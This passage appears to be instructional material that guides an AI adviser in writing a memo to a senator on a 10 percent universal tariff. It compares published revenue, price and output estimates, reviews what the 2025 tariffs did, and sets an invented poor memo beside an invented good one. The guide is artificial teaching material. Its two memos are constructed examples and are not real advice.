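The closest official analysis is CBO's *Effects of Illustrative Policies That Would Increase Tariffs* (2024), which covers the same increase, although existing tariffs were much lower then. Tax Foundation's *Introduce a 10 Percent Universal Tariff* starts from some of the tariffs in force in April 2026. *Donald Trump’s Universal Baseline Tariff* is an earlier estimate from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. *Global 10% Tariffs on U.S. Imports Would Raise Incomes*, from the Coalition for a Prosperous America (CPA), a lobby for domestic producers, is the outlier.

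| | Deficit reduction over ten years | The same, after effects on the economy | Consumer prices | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | $2.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion | +0.6% | −0.3% | No figure |
| Tax Foundation | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | No figure | −0.4% | −395,000 |
| CRFB | $2.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion | No figure | Lower | No figure |
| CPA | Little, since tax refunds use the revenue | Little | +3.3% | +2.9% | +2.8 million |

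The revenue figures may seem low, since the United States imports about $3.4 trillion of goods a year and 10 percent of that is $340 billion. An earlier Tax Foundation analysis, *How Much Revenue Can Tariffs Really Raise for the Federal Government?* (York and Durante, 2025), gives enough detail to explain the difference.

| Step | Ten-year revenue |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of the $39.5 trillion of imports expected without the tariff | $3.95 trillion |
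| People import less and some evade the tariff, which leaves $32.4 trillion to tax | $3.24 trillion |
| Total spending does not rise to cover the tariff, so $10 of every $110 spent is tax | $2.94 trillion |
| Firms have less left for wages and profits, so income and payroll taxes bring in less | $2.17 trillion |
| The economy shrinks | $1.72 trillion |
| Other countries retaliate with matching tariffs | $1.44 trillion |

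The final figure is little more than a third of the first. Someone who multiplies the tariff by current imports gets the arithmetic right but assumes that nobody reacts to the tax.

CBO estimates a smaller loss of output than the Tax Foundation, even though CBO assumed matching retaliation and the Tax Foundation assumed none. The main reason seems to be what happens to the tariff revenue. In CBO's analysis, the revenue reduces government borrowing, which leaves more money for private investment. Without this effect, CBO's estimated loss of 0.3 percent would be nearly twice as large. CBO's headline figure is therefore too optimistic if the senator wants to spend the revenue on a new programme.

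Exchange rates matter most for prices. CBO assumed that the dollar would rise and make imports cheaper, offsetting part of the tariff, but the dollar fell in 2025. York and Durante add that a stronger dollar shifts some of the cost to American exporters rather than removing it. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Fiscal, Macroeconomic, and Price Estimates of Tariffs* (2024) found that each of 12 proposals would initially raise prices by at least 1.2 percent, though even the mildest raised the average tariff by 13 percentage points. It warned that the final increase would depend on how much buyers switched products and how the Fed reacted.

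How much imports fall when their prices rise is also uncertain. York and Durante assumed in 2025 that imports fall by about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. By 2026 their tariff tracker assumed a 2 percent fall, which lowers the estimated revenue from any given tariff.

CBO and CPA both used GTAP, a trade model developed at Purdue University, but their results go in opposite directions. The standard version assumes full employment, so a factory that hires more people has to take them from other employers. CPA changed the model so that extra demand brings in more workers and capital, which would be a reasonable assumption in a deep recession with millions of people out of work. CPA also added $414 billion in tax refunds. The tariff itself would raise only $263 billion, so CPA relied on the predicted growth to pay for the rest.

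The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected much larger losses in the long run. *The Economic Effects of President Trump’s Tariffs* (Boller, Carmody and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the higher tariffs of April 2025 would reduce output by 0.7 to 1.0 percent by 2034 and by 5.1 to 6.3 percent by 2054, depending on how consumers and businesses split the cost. The group assumed that if Americans import less, foreigners earn fewer dollars to invest in the United States, so Americans have to buy more of the government's debt themselves and put less into factories and equipment.

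York and Durante reject the first step. They argue that exports fall along with imports, so the trade deficit and the flow of foreign money hardly change. The American trade deficit fell by only $2.1 billion in 2025, which fits their view. But that year was unusual because companies had rushed to import goods before the tariffs began, and it cannot settle what will happen by 2054. The AI should report the thirty-year loss as a serious possibility that depends on this assumption, and should not average it with the ten-year estimates.

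The adviser should also check estimates for corrections. The Penn Wharton Budget Model first estimated a long-run loss of about 8 percent of output and $58,000 for a middle-income household. Two weeks after the announcement, it fixed an error in the baseline, which lowered the estimates to about 6 percent and $22,000. A language model's training data may include both versions.

### What the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 did

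*Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American tariff rose from 2.6 to 13 percent during 2025. That increase is close to the senator's 10 points, although it varied across countries and products.

The same economists, at the New York Fed and Columbia University, found that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90 percent of the cost. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports their estimates as 94 percent for the first eight months of the year and 86 percent by November. The share paid by foreign exporters therefore rose slightly but stayed small.

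Shoppers paid only part of the American share. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, found that about 26 percent of the tariff increase reached consumer prices, measured against goods less exposed to the tariffs. About a third of this effect was indirect, through American producers who paid more for imported parts or raised their prices because competing imports had become more expensive. The indirect effect took nine to twelve months, so early price data would not have shown it. The result is close to the officials' 0.25, so their figure was plausible for shop prices, though wrong for their formula.

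Forecasts of the total price increase were too high. In August 2025 the Yale Budget Lab expected tariffs to raise prices by 1.8 percent (The Independent, *Trump’s trade war about to cost Americans 1.8% more*). The following April it estimated that the 2025 tariffs had raised them by 0.5 to 1 percent (Pinner 2026, *US Tariffs Hiked Consumer Prices By 0.5% To 1%, Report Says*). Part of the error arose because the forecast assumed an average tariff of 18.6 percent, and tariffs rose less than that assumption implied. Scaled down to the tariff increase that took place, the forecast would have been about 1.2 percent, still somewhat too high.

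Revenue was even harder to predict, mainly because of the courts. Customs duties rose from $79 billion in 2024 to $264 billion in 2025. According to EconoFact, five groups' ten-year revenue estimates for the 2025 tariffs ranged from $2.1 trillion to $2.8 trillion. The Supreme Court's ruling then added about $2 trillion to projected deficits, according to a CBO estimate reported by Fortune, far more than the $0.7 trillion gap between the highest and lowest of the five estimates. The government also had to refund much of the money it had already collected.

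An AI can get even the revenue already collected wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a chatbot with web search found four figures for tariff revenue in 2025: $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It wrongly chose $320 billion. Some of the figures were annual rates calculated from a few months, and the highest included excise duties as well as customs duties. An AI that finds conflicting figures should check what each one measures before choosing.

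The evidence on production is less exact but does not support CPA's forecast. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) reported that the tariffs had raised costs and slowed investment without producing the promised manufacturing boom. The tariffs are an imperfect test of CPA's plan, which included large tax refunds, and the frequent policy changes probably discouraged investment too. York and Durante counted more than 50 in under two years.

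### A simple check on prices

An AI can test any claim about prices with one multiplication:

price increase = tariff × import share of consumption × share of the tariff that reaches shoppers

American output is about $30 trillion a year, so goods imports of $3.4 trillion are about 11 percent of it. As a rough guide, suppose imports also make up 11 percent of what households buy, including the imported parts in American products. If shoppers pay the whole tariff, prices rise by 10% × 0.11, or 1.1 percent. If they pay half, the rise is about 0.55 percent.

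CBO's estimate of 0.6 percent and Yale's finding of 0.5 to 1 percent for 2025 pass this check, but a claim that a 10 percent tariff makes everything 10 percent more expensive does not. CPA's 3.3 percent is also too high to be the direct cost of the tariff, and in CPA's analysis it comes mostly from the predicted boom. The check leaves out American producers who raise their prices because they face less competition, so 1.1 percent is not a strict maximum.

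### The value judgments

The senator may care more about factory workers than about consumers. Suppose the tariff protected 200,000 factory jobs, an invented figure. CBO's estimated loss of 0.3 percent of output is about $90 billion a year in today's economy, so the tariff would break even only if each protected job were worth $450,000 a year. Someone who thinks a factory job holds a town together might accept a high price for it, but few people would accept this one. If the tariff protected two million jobs, the price would be $45,000 a year, and many more people would accept it. Economists cannot say with much confidence which figure is closer to the truth, and the Tax Foundation expects total employment to fall, so workers elsewhere would lose jobs too.

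A second judgment is how much to pay now to have secure supplies in a crisis. Supply security could justify a tariff on medicines or computer chips, but it does little to justify one on coffee or coconut oil, because the United States has few places to grow coffee or coconuts. As Robbins argued about wheat, an economist can accept the goal and still ask whether the same security is available for less.

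The senator also has to decide how much foreigners count. If only Americans count, the 6 to 14 percent of the tariff that foreign exporters paid in 2025 is a gain. Someone who also counts a garment worker in Lesotho, which faced a 50 percent tariff under the April formula, would see a cost. The AI should mention that most of the estimates above cover only effects on the United States.

If the senator mainly wants revenue, the adviser should compare the tariff with another tax. Boller and colleagues compared the April 2025 tariffs with a corporate tax increase that raises the same amount. By 2034 the corporate tax lowers output by 0.7 percent, about as much as the tariffs do. By 2054 it lowers output by only 1.0 percent, while the tariffs lower it by at least 5.1 percent, but that gap depends on the disputed assumption about foreign investment.

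### What economists largely agree on

Economists agree about more than the table of estimates suggests. The Budget Lab at Yale says studies consistently find that domestic consumers and firms bear the burden of a tariff. Most economists also expect a broad tariff to raise prices and slightly reduce output. CBO called its estimates "very uncertain" because the country had not raised tariffs this much in over 50 years, but said their direction fits past experience.

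CPA is right that shop prices often rise by much less than the tariff, but it goes too far in suggesting that foreigners therefore pay a good part of the difference. In 2025 foreign exporters cut their prices only slightly, so American companies must have absorbed most of the difference. An AI should explain CPA's argument if the senator asks about it or is likely to hear it from supporters of the tariff, but giving it equal weight would be false balance.

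### A poor memo and a good one

Both memos are invented, but their figures come from the estimates above. This is the poor one:

> Economists disagree about tariffs. A 10 percent tariff on all imports would raise $2,171.1 billion over ten years and reduce GDP by 0.4 percent. Some studies find that prices would rise, while others predict 2.8 million new jobs. Foreign exporters would share the cost. A 5 percent tariff would be a balanced first step.

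And this is the good one:

> If your goal is to close the trade deficit or raise total employment, I recommend voting against this tariff. If it is secure supplies, I recommend protecting only the goods you are worried about. If it is revenue or protecting manufacturers in general, the tariff could make sense, but only if you accept the costs below. I assume the tariff permanently adds 10 percentage points to today's average of about 12 percent. It would reduce budget deficits by roughly $1.4 to $2.1 trillion over ten years if it stays in force. I expect the lower half of that range, because existing tariffs already discourage imports. Consumer prices would likely (70–85%) end up 0.5 to 1 percent higher, so a household that spends $80,000 a year would pay $400 to $800 more. Output would fall (high confidence), probably by 0.3 to 0.4 percent (medium confidence), though the loss could be nearly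 0.6 percent if Congress spends the revenue instead of borrowing less. Some factories would hire, but by one estimate the country would lose about 400,000 full-time jobs overall. American firms and consumers would pay most of the tariff, as they did in 2025. The main weakness of this advice is that such a broad tariff has few precedents. A deep recession would weaken the case against it, because factories could then hire people who had no other work.

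Economists disagree about the size of a tariff's effects, but much less about their direction. Telling the senator only that "economists disagree about tariffs" is therefore misleading, and it gives the senator nothing to act on. The good memo opens with the choice and shows how it depends on the goal.

The poor memo gives revenue to five digits, although York and Durante's estimate for the tariffs then in force fell by $81 billion between two updates in September 2026. The sentence also contradicts itself, because the $2,171.1 billion estimate assumes the economy stays the same size and the second half of the sentence says it shrinks. The good memo uses estimates that account for the smaller economy, gives a range, and states that the revenue lasts only as long as the tariff does.

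The sentence on prices and jobs presents a well-supported finding and a single lobby's forecast as if they were two sides of a debate. It gives no number for prices, so the senator will remember the 2.8 million jobs. The good memo gives the price increase in dollars for a household. The likelihood it states is a judgment based on CBO's forecast, the experience of 2025 and the simple check, which all give about the same range. Companies that absorbed the first tariffs may pass on more of the next one, so the memo doesn't state a higher likelihood.

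"Foreign exporters would share the cost" is accurate, since they paid 6 to 14 percent of tariff costs in 2025. But most readers would imagine a share closer to half, so a good memo identifies who pays most of the cost.

The 5 percent tariff is the worst part of the poor memo. None of the estimates covers it, and as Weber warned about the middle course, halving a policy does not make it neutral. A senator who wants to protect factories might find 5 percent too low to help, while one who wants lower prices would still oppose it.

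The poor memo has no equivalent of the good memo's second and last paragraphs. If the senator meant to replace the existing tariffs, the second paragraph reveals the misunderstanding before the vote. The senator's staff can use the last paragraph to see what to watch and, if unemployment rises sharply next year, which part of the advice to reconsider.
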